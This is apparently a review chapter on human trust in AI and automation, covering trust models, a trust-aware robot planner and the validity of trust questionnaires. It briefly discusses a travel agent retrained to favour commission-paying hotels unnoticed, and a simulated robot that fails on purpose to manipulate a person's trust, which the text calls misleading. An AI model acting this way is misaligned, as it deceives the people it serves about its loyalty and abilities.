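The contract to choose the best hotel is a harder case. Suppose the company retrains the agent to pick a hotel that pays commission whenever one is nearly as good as the best. The user sees only a comfortable room, so her trust in the agent's loyalty doesn't change, even though the agent is now less loyal. This suggests that her trust was unwarranted even before the retraining, when the agent was serving her well.

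A cruder change, such as sending her to filthy hotels, would soon have lowered her trust. The answer therefore depends on which change one imagines, and the definition doesn't specify which to use. When an agent's maker has interests that conflict with the user's, it makes sense to test the change that the maker would profit from and the user would be least likely to notice.

Friedman and colleagues describe how regular readers of Amazon's book recommendations assumed that the company's staff had chosen the books, until it emerged that publishers sometimes paid to have theirs included. They call this a breach of trust by Amazon and say that it left doubts about almost all of the site's recommendations. Because they attribute the breach to the company, their account doesn't depend on whether a web page can betray someone.

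The word "capable" also fits the agent badly. It could find the consultant the best hotel, but its training leads it to choose another. Jacovi and colleagues say that a developer's intentions are reflected in which contracts the system can keep, so an agent trained to favour certain hotels counts as incapable of impartial choice. That seems right but incomplete. An auditor could check for this bias by sending the agent identical requests, changing only which hotels pay commission, and comparing its choices. The consultant could then base her trust on the auditor's findings.

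But the company can retrain the agent the day after the audit. To keep trusting the agent, she has to trust the company not to retrain it, or to tell her if it does. Jacovi and colleagues leave trust in the developer outside their model. They treat it as indirect trust between people and say that their distinction between warranted and unwarranted trust does not apply to it. Their model therefore does not address whether the consultant should trust the company, which is the question she most needs to answer.

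The reliance-only view handles this case better. Ryan writes that eBay users rely on the auction site's software and trust the company to treat them fairly. By the same reasoning, the consultant relies on the agent and trusts the travel company, and if the agent acts against her interests, she should blame the company.

Trusting the company is not enough, though. An honest company might train its agent on past bookings in which hotels that pay commission are over-represented because an old website listed them first. The agent would then steer customers towards those hotels, which would break the contract even though no one intended it. The consultant therefore needs both tests of the agent and a judgement of the company.

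### Which questions still make sense

Many models of trust in AI include beliefs about both performance and goodwill without specifying whose goodwill. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025), for example, states that AI's lack of agency shifts attention to reliability, accuracy and transparency. It then divides trust in AI into epistemic trust, which is about competence, and social trust, which includes perceived benevolence. The table applies the two philosophical positions to the kinds of question in the HCTS and the Madsen-Gregor scale.

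| What the question is about | If people can only rely on machines | If trust is belief in a contract | Whose properties it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system does its task well | Makes sense, as a reason to rely on it | Makes sense, if it names the task | The system's |
| Using the system is risky | Makes sense | Makes sense, but some risk is a condition of trust | The system's and the situation's |
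| The system acts in my interest | A mistake, unless it means the firm | Makes sense as a claim about what the system does | Unclear |
| The system is interested in my needs | A mistake | Needs rewording, for example as "asks what I prefer" | Unclear |
| Laws and safeguards protect me | Makes sense, as a reason to need less trust | Makes sense, but is not about the system's contract | Those of lawmakers, regulators and the firm |
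| I would miss the system | Makes sense, but is not about trust | Makes sense, but is not about trust | The user's |

The HCTS differs most from the contract view in how it treats perceived risk. Someone who sees no risk in using a system gets full marks on the HCTS's risk questions. For Jacovi and colleagues, that person does not trust the system, because trust requires perceiving some risk. A person with a high score may therefore be confident despite known risks or unaware of any.

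Structural assurance has a similar problem. Friedman and colleagues observe that the more confidence customers have in insurance against fraud, the less they need to trust the seller. Likewise, in Potter's example of the sexist employer, the women can depend on him because of the law, despite his character. The HCTS counts feeling legally protected toward the trust score, but on this view protection is partly a substitute for trust. Both could be true, since protection may make people more willing to use a system without improving their opinion of it. A single total cannot distinguish greater willingness from a better opinion.

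The benevolence questions are the most ambiguous. When a respondent agrees that a chatbot acts in her best interest, she may be thinking of the chatbot, the company or the programmers. In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) gave people identical interactions but told some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. Research of this kind suggests that people can respond to the computer itself as the source, rather than only as a channel for its makers. However, Hong and Sundar (2011) found that people using cloud services judged the system with the service provider in mind. Chatbots run on a company's servers but talk like a person, so respondents could easily take the same question to be about either the company or the chatbot.

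A questionnaire can remove much of the ambiguity by having people rate the agent and the company separately. The consultant could rate one statement about the agent ("It picks the hotel that suits me best, even if another pays the company more") and another about the company ("The company would tell me if it changed how the agent chooses hotels"). If she gave the agent a 4 and the company a 2, making the agent more accurate would do little to raise her trust. The company would do better to publish its commissions and let an outsider check the agent after each update.

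## How trust changes with experience

The consultant's ratings of her AI travel agent describe her trust at a single moment. A month later, after forty good bookings or one that left her without a room, she would answer the same questions differently. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, call such a rating a "snapshot". Two people can report the same trust at the same moment while one is gaining trust and the other is losing it, so researchers need to model how trust changes to predict what either will do next.

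### What people bring and what they learn

In 2015 Hoff and Bashir sorted trust in automation into three layers. As McGrath and colleagues summarise the model, dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with age, gender, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on the difficulty of the task, the workload and the risk, as well as the person's expertise, self-confidence, mood and attention. Learned trust comes from experience of how the technology performs. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* adds that learned trust draws on both past experience and the current interaction.

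A radiologist who starts using a tool that picks out urgent X-rays may be wary of all medical software. She may still be more willing to let the tool choose at four in the morning, with sixty images waiting, than at noon. After several months, she will have seen it catch hundreds of urgent cases and miss a few. Her general disposition to trust software will hardly have changed, but her situation changes by the hour, and she learns a little about the tool from every case. If her trust rating drops between Monday and Friday, the hospital should check her working conditions that week and the tool's errors before considering her personality.

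Hoff and Bashir use "trust" loosely, though. Their dispositional layer is a propensity to trust automation, not trust itself. Part of the situational layer may not be trust either, because a tired radiologist can rely on the tool more without expecting it to perform better.

The model also allows a system's appearance and manner to affect trust only if they change how well people think it performs. Shang and colleagues found that warmth raised trust in a chatbot that gave poor answers, which fits the model only if the warmth made the answers seem better.

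Trust in a machine can begin with faith, although Muir first proposed that it develops from predictability to dependability to faith. Lee and See describe later experiments by Muir and Moray in which faith came first, because the operators had read what the automation was for before they saw it work. Lee and See conclude that trust develops from whatever information is available. Someone who has read an AI product's website may likewise have faith in the product before having any evidence that it works.

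### How distrust sustains itself

In Lee and See's account, trust affects how much people rely on a system, and their reliance determines what they learn about it. An operator who distrusts an automatic pump controller runs the pump by hand, so she can't see how the controller performs. If an engineer repairs it, her distrust may continue because she never sees it working.

High trust can sustain itself too. People check a highly trusted system less often, so they may miss some of its faults, and their trust can keep growing.

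The effect should be stronger for some kinds of automation than for others. The radiologist can read the images in her own order and then check which ones the tool marked as urgent, so she can learn about the tool without relying on it. The pump operator, however, can learn about the automatic controller only by handing over control. Lee and See suggest this may help explain why people tend to leave such controllers either fully on or fully off.

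A small difference in initial trust can become a large one. One new operator may trust the controller just enough to switch it on, while another trusts it slightly too little to do so. The first then sees it work and trusts it more, but the second gets no such evidence.

Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. A wary operator may therefore be the first to notice an improvement, but only if she leaves the automation running.

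### The pasteurisation plant

The best-known equation for changes in trust comes from an experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and rated their trust in it as faults occurred. Lee and Moray then used time-series analysis, which relates each measurement in a sequence to earlier ones. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that Lee and Moray reviewed, give the result. With the products multiplied out, it is:

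trust now = 0.570 × trust before − 0.740 × fault now + 0.296 × fault before + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × performance before

"Before" means one trial earlier. Trust runs from 1 to 10, and performance is a percentage of the best the operator and plant could do together. A fault made the plant depart from the operator's setting by an average of 15, 20, 30 or 35 per cent, coded in the equation as 1, 2, 3 and 4.

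The first coefficient, 0.570, means over half of any change in trust carries over to the next trial. Lee and See call this inertia. The table shows the equation's predictions for a 20 per cent fault (code 2) if performance stays the same.

| | Change in trust if the fault lasts one trial | Change in trust if the fault is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | −1.48 | −1.48 |
| Second trial | −0.25 | −1.73 |
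| Third trial | −0.14 | −1.88 |
| Eventually | 0 | −2.07 |

A fault usually harms performance as well, which lowers trust further. A ten-point fall in performance costs 0.62 points of trust at once.

The equation describes the general pattern well, with two exceptions. Lee and See report that when a fault was permanent, trust declined only until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. The equation has no term for understanding, so it predicts a permanent loss of trust. In the experiment, trust also did not fully recover when the plant became more reliable, although the equation predicts complete recovery once a fault has gone. Lee and See think one reason for the incomplete recovery may be that operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see how the automation behaved.

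The scales cause smaller problems. The coding treats the step from 20 to 30 per cent as equal to the one from 15 to 20. The equation as Raeth and Reising give it would also put trust at 11.4 on a ten-point scale after a long run of perfect performance.

Raeth and Reising wanted to use the equation to predict how much work fighter pilots would leave to automation. They gave their simulated pilots a longer memory for faults, although Moray told them that adding earlier trials had not improved the fit to the original data. They based this change on their reading of the literature, so their predictions about pilots have much weaker support than the original equation.

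### Trust compared with self-confidence

The operators' use of the automatic controllers depended on their self-confidence as well as their trust. In further work published in 1994, Lee and Moray found that operators tended to use the automation when their trust in it was higher than their confidence in their own manual control, and to work by hand when their trust was lower.

If one operator rates her trust in the automation at 7 and her self-confidence at 9, and another rates hers at 5 and 3, the first will probably run the plant by hand and the second will probably leave it to the controllers. A manager who had only their trust scores would wrongly expect the first operator to rely on the automation more.

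In Lee's experiments, a time-series model combining trust, self-confidence and individual biases accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers. The biases represent a lasting preference for manual or automatic control, and Lee found that they matched operators' general attitudes to automation. Some of the variation the model explains therefore comes from lasting differences between operators rather than from changes in trust.

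Later work on automation that people switch on themselves suggests the same thing. *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* describes a small body of research in which the combination of trust and self-confidence affected whether people used the automation, but the automation's accuracy and the difficulty of the task did not. Accuracy could still affect use indirectly, by changing trust.

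### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang's model is simpler. It represents a person's experience of a system with two numbers, α for good experience and β for bad, and predicts trust on a scale from 0 to 1:

trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. These amounts differ between people, but for most people a failure adds more than a success does. The starting values of α and β represent what the person expected before using the system. The model is named after the beta distribution, a probability curve defined by α and β. The formula gives the curve's average, and the curve narrows as the person gains experience.

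Suppose a person starts with α = 2 and β = 1, a success adds 1, and a failure adds 3.

| | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| After nine successes | 11 | 1 | 0.92 |
| After one failure as well | 11 | 4 | 0.73 |

The system was right 90 per cent of the time, but trust is only 0.73. More experience will not close the gap. If *r* is the share of tasks the system gets right, *s* is the amount a success adds and *f* is the amount a failure adds, trust eventually settles at:

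*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

With these numbers, trust would settle at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. The gap between trust and reliability is larger for less reliable systems. Trust would settle at 0.44 for a system that is right 70 per cent of the time, and at 0.97 for one that is right 99 per cent. If successes and failures counted equally, it would settle at *r*.

This fits with studies cited in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, in which people underestimated the reliability of imperfect automation, perhaps because they had expected it to be perfect. But 0.73 and 90 per cent are comparable only if people use the trust scale to state how often they expect the system to be right. Whether trust should equal reliability is a question about calibration.

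Guo and Yang tested the model on existing data from 39 people who controlled four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. The drones' warnings were right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's time-series model.

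The model had a good deal of help in the test, receiving each person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that. It was least accurate when it received only every twenty-fifth. Guo and Yang also modified the rival models to use the drones' performance record but not people's behaviour, such as their interventions. The result shows that the model can fill the gaps between a person's ratings, which is easier than predicting trust from a system's record alone.

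The model also did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang found one group whose trust followed it closely, another whose trust fluctuated, and a third, whom they call disbelievers, whose trust stayed low throughout. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics (2024)* reports that these characteristics can predict a person's group with 70 per cent accuracy, which is useful only if assigning everyone to the largest group would be less accurate.

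An extension called *TIP (2023)* also accounts for what people hear from others. Someone who learns that a colleague trusts a robot compares the colleague's trust with their own and updates α and β accordingly. The pump operator, who no longer uses the repaired controller, could therefore learn about it from a colleague who does. *TIP* assumes that colleagues report their trust truthfully.

### When the order of events matters

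In the basic Beta model, the order of events does not affect the final level of trust. If the failure comes first, trust falls from 0.67 to 0.33, a much larger drop than the one from 0.92 to 0.73. But the nine successes that follow raise it to the same final value, 0.73.

The order of events matters in Lee and Moray's equation because the effect of each event fades. A fault in the latest trial lowers current trust more than the same fault ten trials earlier. The Beta model would behave similarly if α and β both shrank a little before each new event.

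Some experiments have found instead that early events affect trust more than later ones. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, found that a robot's success raised trust more if it came early in a task. They also cite work by Desai and colleagues in which early failures left trust much lower than late failures did. McGrath and colleagues report that human co-workers' early performance also affected trust more than their later performance.

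The feedback loop is one explanation for why early events matter so much. Suppose the person in the Beta example uses the system only while her trust is at least 0.5. If the failure comes last, she sees all ten results and her trust ends at 0.73. If it comes first, her trust falls to 0.33 and stays there, because she stops using the system before she sees the nine successes. The order of the same ten results therefore determines whether she keeps using the system, even though order doesn't affect the trust calculation itself.

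This cannot explain Chen and colleagues' result, because their participants kept watching the robot whatever they decided. People may also form a first impression that shapes how they interpret later events.

### Planning around a user's trust

A machine can also use a model of trust to make its own decisions. Chen and colleagues built a planner for a robot arm that clears a table with a person's help. The table holds three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or pick up the object themselves.

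The robot cannot observe trust directly, so the planner keeps a probability for each of seven levels of trust. It raises the probability of high trust when the person lets the robot continue, and of low trust when the person steps in. The planner also predicts how each success or failure would change trust. It then looks for the sequence of actions with the best expected total score, including the effect of the present move on later ones. Engineers call this kind of model a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

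The scores show why trust matters more for some objects. The team gains 3 points if the robot moves the glass safely, loses 9 if the robot breaks it, and gets nothing if the person steps in. If *b* is the person's belief that the robot will succeed, the expected score from letting it try is:

3*b* − 9(1 − *b*)

This is positive only if *b* is above 0.75. In Chen and colleagues' formula for human choices, a person who gives the robot a 60 per cent chance of success would let it continue about 14 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent, that rises to about 86 per cent. Dropping a bottle carries no penalty, so even a distrustful person has little reason to step in.

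The planner therefore moved the bottles first and left the glass until later. Chen and colleagues compared it with a planner that ignored trust and started with the glass. In an online experiment, 201 participants stepped in 31 per cent less often for the glass when the robot took trust into account. In an experiment with a real robot, 20 participants did so 71 per cent less often. Teams also scored higher with the trust-based planner in both experiments.

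However, average trust did not differ significantly between the two planners. The planner that took trust into account did better by attempting the risky object at the right time, and an average trust score would not have shown this benefit.

The evidence that the planner needs to model trust is also weaker than it appears from the results. A model of people's choices that included trust fitted the data only slightly better than one that did not (log-likelihoods of −153.37 and −156.40), and it had at least three more adjustable parameters. Moving the safest objects first is a sensible rule even for a robot with no model of trust.

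In these experiments the robot never failed. Chen and colleagues then simulated one that would drop the glass nine times out of ten. The planner had the robot reach for the can first, to see whether the person would step in. If the person did not, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles, so that the person would trust it less and pick up the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this planner averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a planner designed to maximise trust.

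This clearly shows that more trust can make a team perform worse. But deliberate failure is a poor way to lower trust, because it misleads the person about what the robot can do with bottles. Chen and colleagues chose it because their robot arm could not speak. A robot with a screen could warn people that it often drops glasses. *Getting to Know One Another (2020)* describes a later planner that improved both performance and trust by calibrating what the person and the robot believe about each other's intentions and abilities.

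### Trust in a working team

Many people work with the same AI system for months. CHAI-T, McGrath and colleagues' framework for teams of people and AI, divides this work into episodes. Each episode's inputs are the characteristics of the people, the technology and the setting. Team processes, such as planning, coordination and checking one another's work, turn these inputs into trust and results, which then become inputs to the next episode.

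McGrath and colleagues give the example of people and AI monitoring a radio telescope together. In one episode, the AI finds a reading it cannot identify and alerts an astronomer, who investigates and tells the AI what caused it. If the alert was useful, the astronomer may respond faster next time, and the AI may have learned to recognise the cause.

Unlike the equations, the CHAI-T framework treats checking and communication as things a team can change. McGrath and colleagues suggest that explanations and close monitoring may matter most early on and become less necessary later. But the framework contains no coefficients and does not predict how much trust will rise or fall. Researchers have to choose the relevant inputs for each team from more than 470 in the literature, and then test whether they matter.

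### When the system itself changes

Guo and Yang assume that a system's abilities stay the same, as do Chen and colleagues. But AI products change with updates, which can make a user's past experience a poor guide to a product's current abilities. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues studied a simple version of this problem in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024). Ninety-eight people judged whether images contained more blue or more orange, with advice from an automated aid. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50 to 100 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the other.

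Trust declined after a delay in the group whose aid got worse, but it also declined in the group whose aid got better. Trust in the improving aid did not rise even in the last fifty trials, when the aid made no mistakes. In a second experiment, with 49 people, the aid started at 70 per cent accuracy, and trust rose as the aid improved.

The Beta model cannot reproduce the result for the group whose aid improved from 50 per cent, because every success in the model raises trust. But the model assumes that people see whether the system was right. Rittenberg and colleagues gave participants no feedback, and the images were so finely balanced that participants could not easily judge the aid's advice for themselves. Consistent with this, reliability affected trust more among people who were more confident in their own judgement.

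Lack of feedback is probably not the whole explanation. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence (2025)* describes a similar experiment in which people received immediate feedback. The aid's starting reliability affected their trust, but trust still did not follow later changes in reliability. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes (2024)* also found that people have trouble noticing when a robot becomes more or less reliable.

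In the group whose aid improved from 50 per cent accuracy, participants' own answers became more accurate as the aid did, even though they said they trusted it less. They were probably following its advice at least some of the time, but Rittenberg and colleagues did not measure reliance directly.

In the Beta model, long experience with a system can keep trust too high after an update makes the system worse. Suppose the consultant's travel agent has completed 90 bookings correctly and failed at 10. With the earlier numbers, α is 92, β is 31, and her trust is 0.75. An update then makes the agent wrong half the time. After ten more bookings, five correct and five wrong, her trust has fallen only to 0.68. A new customer who saw only those ten bookings would have a trust of 0.30.

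Warning the consultant about the update could help, even without telling her whether the agent had become better or worse. She could reasonably keep her opinion but hold it less firmly, which in the model means dividing both α and β by, say, ten. Her trust would still be 0.75 on the day of the update, but the same ten bookings would lower it to 0.44. In CHAI-T's terms, she would return to the close monitoring of an early episode.

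One overall number can also hide the most important change. If an update makes the X-ray tool better at reading chests and worse at reading wrists, its average accuracy may stay the same. The radiologist's overall trust would still be right, but she would be checking the wrong images.

AI agents raise a further difficulty, because their users often discover mistakes late or not at all. Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes each task either succeeds or fails and that the person knows the result immediately. The consultant may not discover a wrong date until she reaches the hotel, and may never learn that there was a cheaper flight. If she doesn't notice a mistake, she will count the task as a success. If an agent is right 70 per cent of the time but she notices only a third of its mistakes, her trust will settle at 0.75, the same as if it were right 90 per cent of the time and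 she noticed every mistake.

It is also uncertain how well these models describe months of use. Guo and Yang's data cover about an hour per person, and they call for longer studies. Feelings may change differently from judgements over longer periods. In *Understanding The Development of Human Trust in Social Robots*, Ning (2025) had people talk with a social robot about cards over three rounds. Their emotional trust rose gradually, while their cognitive trust stayed about the same. The task was a form of fortune-telling, so they had little chance to judge the robot's competence. If emotional trust also grows over months of use, people may stay attached to a chatbot after an update makes its answers worse.

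## What trust questionnaires measure

Lee and Moray's equation and the Beta model both treat people's trust ratings as accurate measures of trust. Whether the ratings are accurate depends on the questions. A questionnaire is reliable if people answer it consistently, and valid if their answers reflect what the researchers want to measure. It can be reliable without being valid, because people can give consistent answers to questions that measure something other than trust.

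### The most popular scale

In 2000, Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published a 12-statement scale of trust in automated systems. Razin and Feigh found that it was the most used published instrument, appearing in more than a fifth of the 173 experiments they reviewed. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) shows that researchers now use it with chatbots too.

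People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements are negative: the system is deceptive, behaves in an underhanded way and will cause harm, and the respondent is suspicious and wary of it. The other seven are positive: the system provides security, has integrity, and is dependable and reliable, and the respondent is confident in it, can trust it and is familiar with it.

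Jian and colleagues started from a list of 176 words rather than a theory of trust. They kept 30 and grouped them by how close people found their meanings. Razin and Feigh point out several weaknesses in this method. The groups came from the judgements of only 30 students. Jian and colleagues dropped words such as "competence" and "predictability" because they were not clearly positive or negative. They also used the groups that emerged when the students thought about trust between people, although the groups for machines were different.

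As a result, the item "The system is reliable" represents a group of words that includes "honesty", "friendship" and "love". But someone who calls a lane-keeping system reliable is more likely to mean that it works every time. This may be why scores on the scale correlate well with scores on capability scales, even though the scale's designers largely removed that subject.

### One factor or two?

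Jian and colleagues found that ratings of trust and distrust were almost exact opposites, with correlations of about −0.95, and concluded that the scale measures one thing. Many researchers therefore reverse the answers to the negative items, by subtracting them from 8, and average all twelve answers. But in 2008 Spain and colleagues tested whether the scale measures one thing or two, and found separate but related factors for trust and distrust. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of such studies, argues that adding the reversed answers to the others mixes up trust and distrust.

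Scharowski and Brühlmann tested the scale on 1,485 people in the United States in a preregistered experiment, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data. Each person watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, and filled in the scale after each. One of the two systems performed well and the other badly. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000.

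The researchers then compared a model with one factor and a model with two, using three standard measures of fit.

| Measure | What it shows | Target | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | Misfit, allowing for the model's complexity | Below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR | Typical gap between real and predicted correlations | 0.08 or less | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI | Improvement on a model in which the answers are unrelated | 0.95 or more | 0.887 | 0.952 |

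The one-factor model missed all three targets. The two-factor model met two, so it fits clearly better, but still not closely. The one-factor model's failure is more striking because the analysis combined ratings of good and bad AI. Good behaviour raises trust and lowers distrust, so combining the ratings should make trust and distrust look more like opposites than they would among users of a single product.

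Combining the ratings probably also made the scale look more reliable. Cronbach's alpha was 0.94 for the trust statements and 0.88 for the distrust statements. For the seven trust statements, an alpha of 0.94 implies an average correlation of about 0.69. Razin and Feigh recommend 0.15 to 0.50, since higher figures suggest that the statements repeat one another. But almost everyone who saw the bad chatbot will have given it low marks throughout, and that alone raises the correlations.

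The wording may also have produced the two factors, as it may have for the risk statements in Sun and colleagues' survey. Every distrust statement is negative and every trust statement is positive. Scharowski and Brühlmann acknowledge this, but give theoretical reasons for separating trust from distrust. They also found that positive emotions were moderately related to trust but only weakly related to distrust. A better test would include statements such as "I would hesitate to leave this task to the AI", which is negative but about willingness, and "The AI is open about its aims", which is positive but about deception. If answers still grouped by subject, wording could not explain the two factors.

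The experiment was a rather easy test of validity, because people would obviously think poorly of a chatbot that cannot compare two numbers. Average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, with a similar gap for the cars. The result does not show that the twelve-statement scale could distinguish a chatbot that is right 95 per cent of the time from one that is right 90 per cent of the time.

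Participants rated the car videos much riskier than the chatbot videos (64 versus 27 out of 100), but their trust scores for the two technologies were almost the same. This fits Mayer and colleagues' view that trust and risk are separate. It also means the trust score alone cannot show who would get into the car.

### What an average hides

On this scale, as on the HCTS, people can have the same overall score for different reasons. In this invented example, the last column is the average of all twelve answers after reverse-scoring the negatively worded items.

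| User of a chatbot | Trust | Distrust | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has never used it | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.67 |
| Has used it a little, without strong views | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.67 |
| Has seen it write fine poems and invent scientific references | 4.6 | 5.6 | 3.67 |

The new user has no basis for trust or distrust, but gets a lower score for being unfamiliar with the system, although unfamiliarity is not a lack of trust. The user who has seen the poems and the false references has good reasons for both trust and distrust. A company might offer the new user a demonstration, but for the other user it should fix the references. Scharowski and Brühlmann therefore recommend reporting trust and distrust separately.

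Even with two scores, researchers cannot tell which tasks a person has in mind. The students in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* trusted ChatGPT to summarise, write code and find information, but not to cite references. For a system that does many things, asking about each task is more useful than refining an overall score.

### Sixty-two instruments

Razin and Feigh identified 62 trust questionnaires with more than two questions. A third of the experiments they reviewed used questions the experimenters had written themselves, and 12.6 per cent used a single question. A single question is quick enough to repeat during a task, but the answers vary more from one occasion to the next and don't show why they changed.

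About a quarter of the instruments came with no analysis of reliability or validity, and another quarter with only Cronbach's alpha. Even when an instrument has been checked, the results may not apply if its wording is changed, and Scharowski and Brühlmann cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the statements they borrow.

Razin and Feigh nevertheless argue that the better instruments have much in common. Of 25 questionnaires with several factors, 76 per cent included a belief about the system's capability. Sixty per cent included what Razin and Feigh call affective trust, the belief that the system will support the user's goals, and 36 per cent included structural trust, the belief that it will follow norms and laws. All three were related to overall trust, with average partial correlations of 0.47, 0.37 and 0.40 respectively. (A partial correlation allows for the other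 beliefs in the model.)

The agreement depends partly on how Razin and Feigh sorted the factors. They put benevolence, helpfulness, safety and the developers' intentions under affective trust, although a user could easily hold one of these beliefs without the others. In addition, 15 of the 29 relationships they examined each came from a single study. The comparison supports asking about more than capability, but it does not show that scores from different questionnaires are interchangeable.

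Two reviews suggest that weak theory is part of the problem. *Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Ueno, Sawa and colleagues, 2022) found that most work did not use established models of trust and left out important details of its methods. *Trust models and theories in human–computer interaction* (Gulati, McDonagh and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 studies, of which 22 used theories from fields such as psychology, economics and communication, and found few standardised, properly tested instruments. Without a model, a researcher has no clear reason to include one belief in a questionnaire and leave out another, and a low score is hard to explain.

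### From scores to behaviour

In Razin and Feigh's analysis, overall trust had a partial correlation of 0.63 with intention to use a system, after a correction for unpublished results. But intention is also measured by questionnaire, often a minute after the questions about trust. Trust is much more weakly linked to what people actually do.

Colleen Patton's dissertation, *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use*, reviews experiments that measured both trust and reliance, which it calls dependence. The 25 correlations averaged 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2 per cent of the differences in reliance. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, though the highest came from an experiment with six people. The published review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), calls the average correlation "quite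 low".

Imprecise measurement explains some of the weakness, because random error lowers correlations. The standard formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the trust score × reliability of the behavioural measure)

If the trust score has a reliability of 0.8 and the behavioural measure 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.15 implies a true correlation of about 0.24, which is still small.

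These correlations compare different people, and one person's rating of 5 may mean the same as another's 7. Trust ratings could therefore be a poor guide to which operator will use a system most, but a better guide to when a particular operator will use it more. They may also help compare versions of a system. Patton and Wickens found that greater reliability increased both trust and reliance, but increased trust ratings twice as fast. A team that makes its product more reliable should therefore expect trust ratings to rise more than reliance.

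Recent studies with AI assistants give a wider range of results. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested ways of presenting answers about research papers. With an ordinary interface, people who trusted the language model more edited its text less (a correlation of 0.57). When the interface showed the evidence for each claim, trust no longer correlated significantly with editing. This could be a good sign if people were judging the claims rather than acting on a general opinion of the model. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured whether people changed their minds about an expert's opinion after talking to a chatbot. Of several kinds of trust, only trust in the chatbot's competence predicted reliance, with a coefficient of 0.21.

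*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between trust and agreement with AI advice across all participants, but a negative correlation within each of the three groups, between −0.17 and −0.35. Both results can be true only if the groups differed greatly in average trust and agreement, so the overall correlation is weak evidence that a more trusting person is more likely to follow advice.

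*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports the clearest mismatch between ratings and behaviour. In one experiment, participants who received feedback on an unhelpful assistant rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, yet followed its advice on 61 per cent of the final trials. Without feedback, participants' ratings still partly reflected the assistants' quality, but their reliance did not. A questionnaire may therefore reveal doubts that don't show in people's behaviour.

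### Why people rely on what they distrust

A busy person may lack the time to act on their doubts. Patton's review found too few studies of workload to settle how it affects the link between trust and reliance, and their results conflict. But in an experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues, people who felt a heavier workload looked at the automated task less even though they trusted the automation less. In Zhang and Yang's experiment, people also looked less as the workload rose, while their trust stayed the same. Less checking was therefore not a sign of more trust in either experiment.

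If a rule requires everyone to use a tool, as at the radiologist's hospital, their use does not vary and so cannot correlate with trust. Hoff and Bashir expect a weaker link between trust and use where people have less freedom to decide, or where they cannot tell how much the automation is helping.

Low stakes can also lead people to follow advice they distrust. A participant in an online experiment usually loses little by following bad advice, and accepting it is quicker than working out the answer. The same participant might reject advice they distrusted if it were about their savings.

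Self-confidence also affects whether people use automation. Patton found the same pattern as Lee and Moray in experiments where people managed a warehouse or looked for hostile ships. Patton also cites a 1995 study by Riley in which people's self-confidence influenced their use of automation but did not accurately reflect their skill. An unskilled but confident person may therefore ignore a system that they trust and need.

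### Agreement, switching and checking

Some researchers avoid questionnaires and infer trust from behaviour. This creates the opposite problem, because each behaviour has causes other than trust.

| Measure | What researchers count | What they may mistake for trust |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | How often the final answer matches the AI's | Reaching the same answer independently |
| Switching | How often people adopt the AI's answer after first giving a different one | Doubt about their own answer |
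| Checking (less of it) | How often people look at the AI's work or the original data | Lack of time, skill or interest |
| Use | How often people turn the system on | Obeying a rule, or having no alternative |

Agreement with the AI is the easiest measure to misread. Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions and would get 80 right alone, while the AI gets 90 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will give the same answer to about 74 questions (72 where both are right and 2 where both are wrong) before the person sees the AI's advice. If the person then adopts that advice for half of the other 26, agreement rises to 87 per cent. Reporting that figure as trust would be misleading, because about 74 of the 87 matching answers would have matched without the advice.

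*Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses the switch rate, which leaves out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. In the example, it is 50 per cent. The switch rate is a better measure of the AI's influence, but a person who guessed the first time may switch without having a high opinion of the AI. Measuring it also requires people to answer before they see the advice, and most people don't use chatbots that way.

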